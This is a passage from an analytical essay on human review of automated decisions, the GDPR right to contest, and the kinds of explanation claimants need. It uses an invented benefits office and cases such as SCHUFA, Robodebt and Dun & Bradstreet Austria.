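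The experiment's findings about human oversight depend on the comparison. Professionals who used the generic AI discriminated against women where those who decided alone did not. But they probably discriminated less than an employer who obeyed the AI automatically would have, since they followed it so loosely. The researchers did not report this second comparison, which is the one that matters to an organisation that already uses biased software and is thinking of adding a reviewer. The Commission's own summary, published by the EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim, while the second is plausible mainly because reviewers bring preferences of their own.

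Those preferences also raise the worry that people follow a machine when it confirms what they already believe and ignore it otherwise. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc called this "selective adherence" in a 2023 article on algorithmic advice in the public sector. At the benefits office, a caseworker with a low opinion of young single men might confirm the flags on their claims at a glance and examine everybody else's properly. The software would then make her prejudice seem objective. Gaudeul and colleagues cite this line of work and report that their participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. In their main statistical test, however, the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices to the same degree with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so the software did not increase the influence of their own biases.

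The setting was artificial. Participants knew six facts about each applicant, the "job" consisted of adding up numbers, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. In follow-up sessions, 13 of the professionals described pressures the experiment could not reproduce. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

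### Explanations, feedback and judging first

Showing reviewers why the software reached its result has not helped on average. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on performance from explanations, or from telling people how confident the AI was. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and one in which the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. He also cites evidence that people became worse at detecting a model's mistakes when they could see how it operated.

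Reviewers' ability to catch errors matters more now that software can write out its reasons. A language model could give a caseworker a paragraph on why a claimant's household income seems too high. The paragraph might be well argued even if it relies on another person's wage record, and the caseworker can't question the model as they could a colleague. Most research on explanations predates these systems, so it is partly a guess that fluent reasons would mislead reviewers more than a list of weighted factors does. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* is more optimistic, observing that millions of users have easily spotted factual errors in ChatGPT. But this doesn't show what share of errors users catch, because errors they don't know enough to recognize go unnoticed.

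Perhaps reviewers fail because nobody tells them when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn. When people received feedback on outcomes, human–AI combinations tended to do better. Explanations were associated with gains when participants also had feedback, and with losses when they did not. A plausible reason is that an explanation is useful only to someone who can find out whether it was any good.

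The reanalysis compares studies that may differ in ways other than feedback, and its authors call the benefit of feedback tentative. The Parliament Magazine article reports contrary evidence from its authors' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Only experiments that give feedback to some reviewers and not others, with everything else the same, could settle whether feedback helps.

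At the benefits office the feedback would be sparse and lopsided. The caseworker learns that she wrongly confirmed a flag only if the claimant complains. If one in five complains, she never hears about the other four-fifths of these errors, and she may well conclude that she is doing fine. Green considers another approach promising, in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Such "cognitive forcing" has improved results in some experiments. It would work less well at this office, because the caseworker knows that every file she receives has been flagged. She could judge without that knowledge only if the office mixed in unflagged files, which would add to her work.

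### Reviewers at work

Laboratory studies measure errors well but simplify the job. Records from real organisations show how often staff changed an output, but rarely whether they should have.

The best counterexample to Green comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a screening tool to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool estimates how likely it is that a child will be removed from home within two years, and supervisors have full discretion over the decision. Green acknowledges an evaluation which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors, probably because they had information about the family from outside the score, much as a caseworker has the file. The finding is valuable because the evaluators could tell which scores were wrong. The Parliament Magazine article also counts child welfare staff among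 the cases where oversight worked. One tool in one county doesn't overturn the rest of the evidence, but it shows that oversight does not always fail.

The reverse seems to have happened in Poland's employment offices, where advisers rarely changed the software's profiles. The advisers were under pressure not to make changes, so they probably missed some errors, though a low override rate alone would not prove it.

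The EDPS treats Britain's Harm Assessment Risk Tool as a classic case of automation bias. Durham's police introduced it in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. This is concerning, but it doesn't establish automation bias as the term is normally defined, which requires that officers followed the tool despite evidence they should have heeded. To show that they did, someone would need to find cases in the files where the score was wrong and the officer could have known it.

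In the United Kingdom, organisations that use AI report more human oversight than the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has found in recruitment. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government study of organisations that have adopted AI. In it, 84% said that they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. On 31 March 2026 the ICO also published findings from more than 30 employers about automated decisions in hiring. According to *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-making* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO found that employers often rely solely on recruitment tools without effective human oversight. It also found that employers did not consistently let candidates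 challenge decisions, that many told candidates too little about how they used automation, and that many had skipped the required assessment of data protection risks or done it badly.

The two sets of findings can both be accurate, because the survey covered AI of every kind, most of which makes no decisions about people, while the regulator looked only at hiring. But a manager who glances down a shortlist may also sincerely tell a survey that she checks the software's outputs, though she never sees the applicants it left off. Organisations' own labels can mislead too. The ICO reports that in 2024, 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making. It attributes the low figure partly to the many organisations that call their systems "decision support" because a person is involved. Whether that label is right depends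 on what the person does, which a survey of managers cannot establish.

Thirty-odd employers are too few to show how common poor oversight is across the country. The ICO's findings also concern whether employers had a real review process, and do not measure how many mistakes a good one would catch.

Regulators elsewhere in Europe will soon have more evidence on human review. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its next coordinated enforcement action, which will start during 2027. National authorities that choose to join will examine how employers that screen candidates with automated tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access to information. They can ask for logs and reviewers' notes, so they could find out how often recruiters opened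 the applications that the software had ranked low. If they also tested recruiters with altered scores, they would learn something about how well recruiters review applications, not only whether they do.

### One wrong flag in five

None of this evidence gives a catch rate for the invented benefits office, so this example assumes one of 20%. Suppose the caseworker reads all 725 flags before any payment stops, clears 20% of the wrong ones and never clears a correct one. Of the 485 wrong flags, she clears 97 and confirms 388. The office then makes 628 suspensions, 62% of them wrong, the same result as when one eligible claimant in five challenged a suspension and won. Her override rate is about 13% of all flags, which might easily reassure a manager even though she misses 80% of the wrong ones.

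Her work is still worth having. At thirteen minutes per flag, she spends about 157 hours a month on the files, or just over an hour and a half for each error she catches. That is little time to spend to keep a household's income from being stopped by mistake. If the office removed her because she misses four out of five wrong flags, all 485 would go uncorrected.

Slightly better software could, however, protect eligible people just as well. The present software wrongly flags 5% of the 9,700 eligible claims. At 4% it would flag 388, as many as remain wrongly flagged after the caseworker's review. If a supplier could achieve this without missing more ineligible claims, the office would also save her time and could ask her to look for the remaining errors. Green responds similarly to the demand that people frequently override algorithms, arguing that if an algorithm is so unreliable that it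 needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

His argument about legitimacy explains why agencies might not do so. Once the office can say that a caseworker checks every flag, the 5% looks less urgent, and critics find it harder to object to the system. The caseworker is also convenient to blame. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the three technology companies involved and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green notes that the Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

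Her review can also make it harder for the 388 to object. If it counts as meaningful, they lose their rights under Article 22, unless a court applies the SCHUFA reasoning because she confirms 87% of the flags. A claimant can hardly know that percentage. It would be perverse if a well-meant review left claimants with fewer ways to object than no review. If one in five of the 388 complained successfully by some other route, about 78 would get their money back and 310 would not.

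Green proposes institutional oversight rather than letting software decide alone. An agency would first have to show in a written report that the algorithm suits the decision and that any human review it promises works. The evidence should come from experiments, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the staff who will use the tool. The public could then review the report, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it before the agency could start using the algorithm. He compares this to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Walter similarly wants reviewers only where somebody has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

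The burden of proof is the most contestable part of this. Green would presume that oversight fails unless the agency proves otherwise, which is reasonable when an agency uses a reviewer to justify adopting a doubtful tool. It is less reasonable when the tool is already running and the only question is whether to add a reviewer, because waiting for proof leaves claimants without one. Gathering proof also need not take much work. The benefits office could learn a good deal about its caseworker in a day by running the test with twenty invented files. The results of such a small test would be imprecise, but they would distinguish someone who catches 20% of wrong flags from someone who catches 80%.

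Another reply does not dispute the evidence, but holds that people may be entitled to a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, notes that the Court of Justice has linked human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions, in SCHUFA and in an earlier case on airline passengers' data. Green himself accepts that some decisions need a person because they involve ethical judgement and the particular circumstances of a case. A claimant might reasonably want somebody to listen to her and take responsibility for the outcome, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. But this is a reason to have a reviewer who hears from the claimant. The caseworker who confirms 628 flags from the files speaks to nobody, so the case for her review has to rest on the 97 errors she catches.

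## How contesting differs from human review, and the arguments for each

To contest a decision, a claimant gives grounds that the controller must answer, whereas human review can take place without the claimant. A caseworker who reads the files and confirms 628 flags has reviewed them all, even though no claimant has contested any. A ground is a reason why the decision is wrong, such as a false record or a misread rule. The controller answers by accepting or rejecting the ground and explaining why.

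Suppose one of the 485 eligible claimants lives with her brother. The software adds his wages to hers, the total exceeds the income limit, and her payment stops. The statute counts only the income of a claimant and her partner, so her brother's wages should not count. But the wage records are accurate, and the office's caseworker manual contains the same misreading of the statute as the software.

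The claimant asks for a human review. A caseworker checks that the wage records belong to the right people, adds them up and confirms the suspension. She has authority and plenty of time, and she reads the whole file carefully. She still repeats the error, because nobody has asked her whether a brother's wages count.

The office might instead offer recourse, which means telling the claimant what she can change to get a different outcome next time. It might tell her, for instance, that her payment would resume if her household's income fell by 300 euros a month. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a toolkit that lists such changes automatically, and cites the objection that this kind of recourse assumes the original decision was correct. If the claimant followed the advice by asking her brother to move out, she would lose his share of the rent to regain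 a payment she was entitled to all along.

Complaining and opting out do not help her much either. The office can settle a complaint by apologising for a slow reply. If she had opted out of automation, a caseworker with the same manual would have stopped her payment by hand. Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a related right to object to the use of their data, but Sarra points out that an objection concerns the processing, while contesting concerns the resulting decision. The controller must always stop when someone objects to marketing, but in other cases it may continue if it has strong enough reasons.

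| What the claimant does | What she can expect from the office | What happens to her brother's wages |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a review | A person looks at the file | The caseworker may count them again |
| Complains | A reply | The reply need not mention them |
| Opts out of automation | A person decides from the start | The caseworker counts them under the same manual |
| Seeks recourse | A list of changes she could make | The list takes for granted that they count |
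| Contests the decision | A ruling on her ground | The office must say why they count, or stop counting them |

The office may insist on its misreading even after the claimant contests the decision, but it will then have given a reason that a court can find wrong. After the caseworker's review, by contrast, she knows only that her household's total is above the limit.

Parking enforcement in Amsterdam includes human review before a fine and a chance to contest it afterwards. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how cars with cameras read number plates and software checks them against a national parking register. If nobody pays within five minutes, a parking inspector examines four photographs to check that the software has read the plate correctly and to look for exceptional circumstances, such as a driver unloading goods. In doubtful cases, the inspector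 sends a colleague on a scooter. If the city then issues a fine, the driver has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs. The inspector can catch a misread plate without the driver's help, but a driver who paid and mistyped her own number plate would have to report the mistake herself, because no photograph could show it.

### Who challenges, and what counts as an answer

Researchers use "contestability" to mean several things. In 2017 Tad Hirsch and colleagues developed a system that evaluates how psychotherapists treat their patients, and they wanted the therapists to be able to challenge it. Alfrink and colleagues quote the Hirsch team's definition, "humans challenging machine predictions". The team proposed four strategies: improving the model's accuracy through testing, making its results legible and traceable, training the users, and monitoring the system for wider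 faults.

The therapists were both the expert users and the people being evaluated. At the benefits office, the caseworker is the expert user and the claimant is the person affected. A better screen for the caseworker helps the claimant only if the caseworker happens to notice the error in the claimant's case. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller therefore distinguish between letting expert users work with a system to improve its results and letting affected people appeal a decision. A design team could do the first very well and still give the claimant no way to appeal.

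Almada's account covers a longer period, since it lets people intervene at every stage of a system's life. If a welfare adviser had seen the list of data that the software adds up, before the software's launch, she might have spotted the brother's wages. But the possibility of human intervention is too weak a definition of contesting, because a caseworker did intervene in the claimant's case and it made no difference.

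Sarra traces the word "contest" to the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties fixed, before witnesses, the dispute that a judge would then decide. He argues from this that contesting is more than stating an opinion, because it requires arguments and evidence, and more than human intervention, because it requires an exchange of reasons between the parties that ends in a judgment. On his account, a controller that automates decisions must provide for such disputes inside its own organisation, and the person affected has a right to be heard, to bring evidence, and to receive a decision from somebody equally distant from both sides.

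This reading also addresses a problem that Sarra finds in Article 22. Since a meaningful review takes a decision outside the article, asking for human intervention might use up the right to contest. A company could exploit this by telling an executive to confirm everything. Sarra answers that the safeguards are arranged in levels, and that using a lower one doesn't remove the higher ones. He adds that if the reviewer merely confirms the result, the machine's decision still stands, and the person affected keeps all the remaining safeguards. Only a reviewer who changes the result makes a new, human decision.

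Treating a reviewer's decision as the machine's is somewhat unfair if she investigated the case thoroughly before agreeing with the software, since she has surely decided something. But it does little harm. The office would have to answer the claimant's ground for contesting the decision, which should be easy if the reviewer did her job. Sarra's account is weaker where it demands a decision-maker equally distant from both sides. The benefits office can hardly be neutral about its own manual, although it could at least give the dispute to somebody who did not write it.

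*The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* likewise treats the right to contest as a due process provision, one that guarantees a fair procedure. Bayamlıoğlu calls it the "backbone provision" and gives it a key role in determining how much a controller must disclose. On this view, the claimant is owed whatever she needs to know to argue that counting her brother's wages is wrong. This explains why the right to contest takes priority over the right to information about the software, which would be of little practical use to her if she could not contest the decision.

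People outside universities tend to think of contesting as an ordinary appeal. In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on ethical principles for AI, one of which was contestability. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions that discussed contesting or related remedies. Respondents disagreed about whether contesting was valuable in itself or as a means to fairness and accountability, but most proposed the complaint procedures, ombudsmen and courts that already deal with human decisions. Several asked for a human reviewer, and one claimed that everybody has a right to a final decision by a person. A policy centre at the University of Queensland thought that the basis for a decision and people's ability to appeal mattered more than who or what had made it.

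### Accuracy and Huq's objection

The usual argument for a human reviewer is about accuracy:

1. Software gets some cases wrong.
2. The person affected often knows something that the software does not.
3. A human reviewer can use this knowledge to correct the error.
4. Reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) offers the most thorough criticism of this argument. Huq, a law professor, considers state decisions that give people benefits or impose burdens on them. He begins with a case that seems to favour a human reviewer. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when a conscientious person looked into it.

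Huq finds the case troubling but thinks it misleads people by drawing attention to one error instead of the errors of the whole system. He accepts the first two premises and disputes the others. Where people and software can do the same task, he argues, software generally makes fewer mistakes, and human corrections tend to add more. His main example is criminal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, non-binding. The differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq thinks Catherine Taylor deserves a better machine, and he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. This is broadly a right to a decision by software that its operators have properly tested and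 corrected.

The sentencing example is weaker evidence about accuracy than it appears, because nobody has an independent list of correct sentences. Huq concedes that a disparity alone does not prove an arrangement is flawed, though he regards racial differences between similar defendants as much harder to defend. His general claim about overrides fits the evidence on forecasting tools fairly well, but it does not fit a task like checking a wage record.

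Huq also rejects a narrower right, under which only people who lose out could appeal to a human. He expects undeserving people to appeal too, and doubts that a reviewer could cheaply tell them from the deserving. Suppose one in five of the benefits office's 725 suspended claimants appeals, whether eligible or not, producing 97 appeals from eligible people and 48 from ineligible ones. An official who granted every appeal would correct twice as many errors as she made. If better software made 240 correct flags and only 48 wrong ones, the same official, at the same appeal rate, would restore about 10 payments correctly and 48 wrongly. Huq's objection is therefore strong when the software is accurate, but weak in the case of the invented office.

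Requiring grounds makes it easier to tell eligible claimants from ineligible ones. An official learns little from a claimant who writes only "please look again". If the claimant writes "the statute doesn't count my brother's wages", the official can check the statute. An ineligible claimant whose own wages exceed the limit gains nothing by making this argument. Some grounds, such as a claim that a couple has separated, are harder to check, so Huq's worry about false stories still applies to them.

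His second reply to the narrower right is that many laws list the relevant facts in advance. If the statute makes eligibility depend only on income, there is no point in hearing about unexpected circumstances. This is right if the software applies the statute. The claimant with the brother wants the office to apply the rule, not make an exception to it, and her argument is easier to settle when the rule lists the relevant facts.

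Huq's third reply is the strongest. He argues that if the software lacks an important fact, the office should improve the software for everyone instead of correcting only the cases of people who appeal, who he expects will often have more money or education. Australia's Robodebt scheme gives this some support. Lyons and colleagues report that a tribunal overturned individual debts because of faults in the whole system, yet the government kept the system running. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful only after a class action lawsuit.

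Even so, the claimant's rent is due before the software will be improved. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest in addition to rules that govern whole systems in advance, and the two seem compatible. Huq accepts that human reviews can help diagnose wider faults, though he worries that appeals take money and staff time away from testing the software. But an office that loses a well-argued appeal learns about an error it would otherwise have had to look for.

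Huq also argues that an erroneous decision is not by itself a legal or moral wrong, because criminal courts also accept that they will convict some innocent people. That is true of errors that a reasonable procedure could not avoid. But a court that refused to read proof of a prisoner's innocence would be doing something much worse than making an error. The same seems true of an office that refuses to consider a claimant's grounds for contesting a decision, however good its software is on average. The accuracy argument is therefore a good argument for a right to be answered, but how well it supports a right to a human reviewer depends on the task and the quality of the software.

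### Dignity

Many people would want a human decision even if software were more accurate. They might argue that a person must decide because an office treats a claimant as an object if it takes away her income without hearing her, and only a person can hear her.

Huq objects that "dignity" is too vague to support a right. A 2011 survey he cites found five meanings in US Supreme Court opinions alone. He also thinks that concern for dignity may be a reason to prefer automated decisions. In a crowded welfare office, an official may rank you within minutes, take a dislike to you and discuss your failings in front of strangers, whereas software does none of this out of malice. Someone who has just left a violent partner might well prefer filling in a form to explaining herself at a counter.

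This is a good argument against forcing everybody to face an official, but a less convincing one against letting a claimant speak to one if she wishes, since anyone who prefers the form can still choose it. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) also criticise the wider habit of justifying algorithms by the flaws of human decision-makers. They think such comparisons overlook the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. A caseworker may be worse than software at estimating incomes but better at recognising that a claimant is too frightened to give a clear account of her household.

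The premise that only a person can hear the claimant is the most doubtful. If the office properly answers her objection, it has treated her reasons as relevant, which is much of what people mean by being heard. But if she later learned that nobody had read her letter, she might feel unheard, even if the reply was correct. Huq suspects that the demand to talk to a human is little more than an "aesthetic preference" about how we deal with the state, one that our children may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, which is sympathetic to Huq, also suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade over time.

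Such preferences can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, replaced a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes with human judgement, which found far fewer of them. But inspecting pipes doesn't involve hearing anyone's side, so wanting a person to do it is quite different from wanting a person to listen to you.

Shany (2023) finds that advocates and lawmakers have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. The paper applies the same criteria to a possible right to a human decision. Since these criteria mostly describe past practice, meeting them would show that the right has the kind of backing earlier rights had, but not that the moral claims are true. The moral claim based on dignity seems to justify making a person available to anyone who asks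 for one, but not a review in which someone only reads the files.

### Legality and responsibility

The argument from legality applies mainly to public offices. An office may stop a payment only for a reason that the statute allows, so a claimant must be able to show that the reason doesn't apply to her. This is useless unless the office has to rule on what she shows. The office therefore owes her an answer, but the argument doesn't require a human to give it.

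Huq replies that states often act without giving reasons, for example when police officers stop people in the street or when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied in advance when they chose the data and the goal. At the benefits office, though, the mistake is in those reasons. Somebody decided long ago that everyone's wages at an address should count, and the claimant needs a way to tell the office that this was wrong. Huq's examples are also less reassuring than he suggests, since many people think the police should explain why they stop someone.

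The case for a human decision-maker is stronger when the statute contains an open standard, such as one that allows payments to continue in cases of "undue hardship". Huq would expect an office that handles thousands of cases to develop informal sub-rules covering nearly everything, which software could then apply. He also says that nobody has a right to mercy, because mercy is at the decision-maker's discretion. But a claimant isn't asking for mercy if the law requires the office to consider hardship. Reasonable officials might disagree about her case, and somebody must take a position and defend it. Software could produce a position, but it is unclear why she should accept it as the office's judgement if nobody there has made one.

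The argument is weaker for a private lender, since no statute entitles the applicant to a loan. It still covers legal limits on lenders, such as bans on discrimination and the duty to keep accurate data. An applicant therefore has a legal ground to object that the lender used somebody else's debts, but not that it was too cautious.

The last common argument for human review is that somebody has to be responsible, and software cannot pay compensation or lose its job, so a person must make the decision. But the controller is responsible whether or not a person makes the decision. Green warned that adding a reviewer can obscure this by shifting the blame to her. One of the Australian submissions argued that accountability should fall on the people or institutions with the power to address the problem. At the benefits office, that is the official who can change the manual and the software. The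 argument therefore supports having a named official who must answer for the system, but gives little reason to have a reviewer for every case.

Adam-Prassl (2026) is more critical, arguing in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right has failed on every one of its justifications, from accuracy to dignity. He proposes moving from protecting human decisions to fostering human agency, through legal mechanisms that go beyond putting a human in the loop. A right to contest might be one such mechanism, since it lets the claimant challenge a decision and obliges the office to respond.

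### Whether software could do the answering

If most of these arguments support only a right to an answer, the office could try to automate the answers too. Sarra finds nothing in the GDPR that clearly prevents this. A controller might set up a second automated procedure for disputes. Its ruling would be a new automated decision, which would be lawful if, for example, the person had consented to it. The person could contest that ruling too and receive a third automated decision, and the process would end only if they expressly requested human intervention.

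Sarra doubts that software should handle disputes at all, because a challenge concerns one person's situation and is hard to reduce to statistics. This may be too sweeping now that language models can read a letter and compare it with a statute. Lyons and colleagues report Almada's suggestion that a trusted third party's algorithm could review a decision, which might also protect a supplier's trade secrets. *Designing for Contestation* raises the difficulty that an algorithmic review might simply produce the same decision again. Whether it would depends on what the claimant disputes and what the reviewing software can change.

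If she says that a wage record belongs to somebody else, software could probably check the identity numbers and restore her payment within minutes. If she says that a brother's wages do not count, a language model might well find the right section of the statute, but it could help her only if the office had authorised it to override the office's manual. An office willing to do that would do better to correct the manual. If she pleads hardship, or argues that the threshold stops too many eligible people's payments, an automated reply could explain the existing policy, but somebody with authority would have to decide whether to keep it.

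According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), Nevada has planned to have an AI tool read hearing transcripts and documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim for unemployment benefits. At least one human referee would review each recommendation and either sign or revise it. The state aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

Claimants would still have had a hearing, which is more than most automated systems offer. But if the five minutes includes the referee's review, the referee would mostly be checking whether the draft sounds right, because nobody can read a hearing transcript and the evidence in that time. The plan also has the state's employment department investigate whenever a referee disagrees with the tool. This might reveal faults in the tool, but it also gives a busy referee a reason to sign the draft, in which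 case a person who contested an automated refusal would receive a second one signed by a referee.

A more defensible arrangement would let software accept a ground and restore a payment at once, but allow only a person to reject one, after reading the claimant's letter and before seeing any draft. Some ineligible claimants would learn which grounds the software accepts, so the office would have to check a sample of restored payments afterwards. This seems tolerable because the claimant can't put off paying her rent, whereas the office can try to recover an overpayment later.

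## What a person must be told in order to contest

The claimant who lives with her brother can argue that his wages do not count only if she knows that the office counted them. If the office tells her only that her payment has stopped because she no longer meets the conditions, she can do little more than insist that she does. To raise an objection the office has to answer, she needs to know that software made the decision, which data it used, how it got from the data to the suspension, and why the office thinks the suspension is right under the statute.

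### Notice and data

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a controller to tell people that it takes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. Organisations usually do this in a privacy statement, before they have decided anything. A claimant who saw such a statement when she applied a year ago cannot tell from it whether software or a caseworker stopped her payment this month. The office should therefore tell her which it was in the letter announcing the suspension, or she may not realise she has rights under Article 22. Nearly two in five of 1,480 Dutch residents surveyed did not know about their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

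She is also entitled to a copy of her data under Article 15, and the Dutch data protection authority takes this to include data that the organisation produced itself, such as a risk score. Suppose the office's reply lists her earnings as 900 euros a month, her household's income as 2,300 euros, and the software's score for her claim as 80. She can check the 900 euros against her payslips, but she can't tell whether the 2,300 euros is wrong until she knows how the office defines a household.

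### Why an accurate explanation may not be enough

An explanation describes how a system produced an output, and a justification gives reasons why a decision is right under the rules that govern it. The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer use this distinction as the basis for their work on contesting decisions. An explanation succeeds if it is accurate and people can understand it. A justification appeals to a norm outside the system, such as a statute, so people can dispute it by showing that it misstates the norm.

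Suppose the office explains that its software added up the wages of everybody registered at the claimant's address and found the total 300 euros above the limit. This is true, and if she objects, the office can run the software again to show it. But to justify the suspension, the office would also have to claim that the statute counts the wages of everybody at an address. That claim is false, as a welfare adviser could show from the statute.

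Kolarova and Schmude (2025) write in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires "transparency of rationale" as well as transparency of the system. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than access to an algorithm's inner workings does.

Henin and Le Métayer also designed an interactive tool, Algocate, that produces evidence for and against a decision based on norms. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the tool is hard to use in practice because somebody must first write all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. That seems more feasible for a benefits statute with an income limit than for a lender's idea of a good borrower.

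### One suspension, four disclosures

The claimant might have five kinds of grounds for contesting the decision. The data may be wrong. The office may be using a rule that the law does not contain. It may have applied the right rule wrongly to her case. It may have relied on a factor the law does not allow. Or her circumstances may be exceptional in a way the law recognises, such as hardship. Which of these she can raise depends on what the office discloses.

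Suppose first that it sends her the formula:

*s* = 50 + (*h* − 2,000)/10 + 5*m*

Here *s* is the score, *h* is the household's monthly income in euros, and *m* is the number of times the claimant has moved house in the past year. The software flags every claim with a score above 50. With her own values, *h* = 2,300 and *m* = 0, she can redo the sum and get 80, so she would notice an error in the arithmetic. She might also object that the statute does not mention moving house. This factor made no difference to her, but someone with an income of 1,980 euros and one move would score 53 and lose a payment they were entitled to. She can't see the actual mistake, because it is in the definition of *h*. This formula is also unusually short, and if it had several hundred terms, she would probably notice nothing wrong.

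Suppose instead that the office names the main factors: "Your household's income was the most important factor in this decision." She earns only 900 euros, so she may suspect a false wage record. The office will check the records, find them accurate and reject her challenge. If the list leaves out minor factors, she won't learn about house moves either.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the data that would have led to a different result. The office could write, "If your household's income had been 300 euros lower, you would have been paid." This is short and easy to understand, and if she looks up the limit, she can work out that the office used a figure of 2,300 euros. But the explanation, like an offer of recourse, assumes that the office counted the right people. Counterfactuals are most revealing when they vary something that should not matter. PPC Land reports a case,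 which the Dutch authority cites, of a man in Finland who asked why software had refused him a loan. He learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

Finally, the office could state the rule and the evidence: "The statute sets a limit of 2,000 euros for a household. We count everybody registered at the address. Wage records show 900 euros for you and 1,400 euros for your brother." This resembles the "statement of reasons" that people can request under Australian administrative law. *Designing for Contestation* describes that statement as containing the findings on important facts, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision. The claimant can check each step against the statute and see whether the office has considered hardship.

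| What the office discloses | Wrong data | Wrong rule | Wrong application | Unlawful factor | Exceptional circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with her values | Yes | Rarely | Only the arithmetic | Yes | No |
| Main factors | Sometimes | No | No | Only if the office lists it | No |
| Counterfactual | Sometimes | No | No | Only if the office varies it | No |
| Rule and evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if it affected only the flag | Yes |

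Telling people the rule and the evidence behind a decision gives them the most grounds to contest it, but it can leave out why the software flagged them. The software might flag a claim mainly because the claimant has moved often, and the office might then find a lawful reason to stop the payment. Its letter would be correct but would not mention the moves. If the software searched only the files of people from certain neighbourhoods, every suspension might be justified even though the selection was discriminatory. The claimant therefore needs both a justification and a full list of the factors the software used.

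Freiesleben and colleagues give a more general reason why counterfactuals are weak grounds for a challenge. An applicant might argue that someone almost identical to her would have received the loan. At best, this shows that one of the two decisions is wrong, but not which one. It may not even show that, since a lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old. Lists of weighted factors have a similar weakness. If a list implies that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, the model is probably wrong about somebody like her, but not necessarily about her.

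They think that some other evidence should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. One kind is a data error whose correction would change the result, and they would let people test this by running the model on altered inputs. Another is relevant evidence that the software never considered, such as a student's earlier drafts of an essay that the software flagged as cheating.

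Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges to the decision-maker's own norms. That is reasonable for a lender, which chooses its lending policy within the law, but too narrow for a public office. The office cannot defend a misreading of the statute by saying it followed its own standard consistently.

### The ruling on a ten-euro phone contract

For years it was unclear whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, because only its preamble mentions one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found the right in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

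A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman known as CK a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency claimed a trade secret and refused to tell her more. An Austrian court ruled against it in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. When CK challenged this, a court in Vienna found signs that the agency's information was false. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and had shown her a score that suggested very good credit, but the phone company had received a result that led it to refuse the contract.

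The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information.

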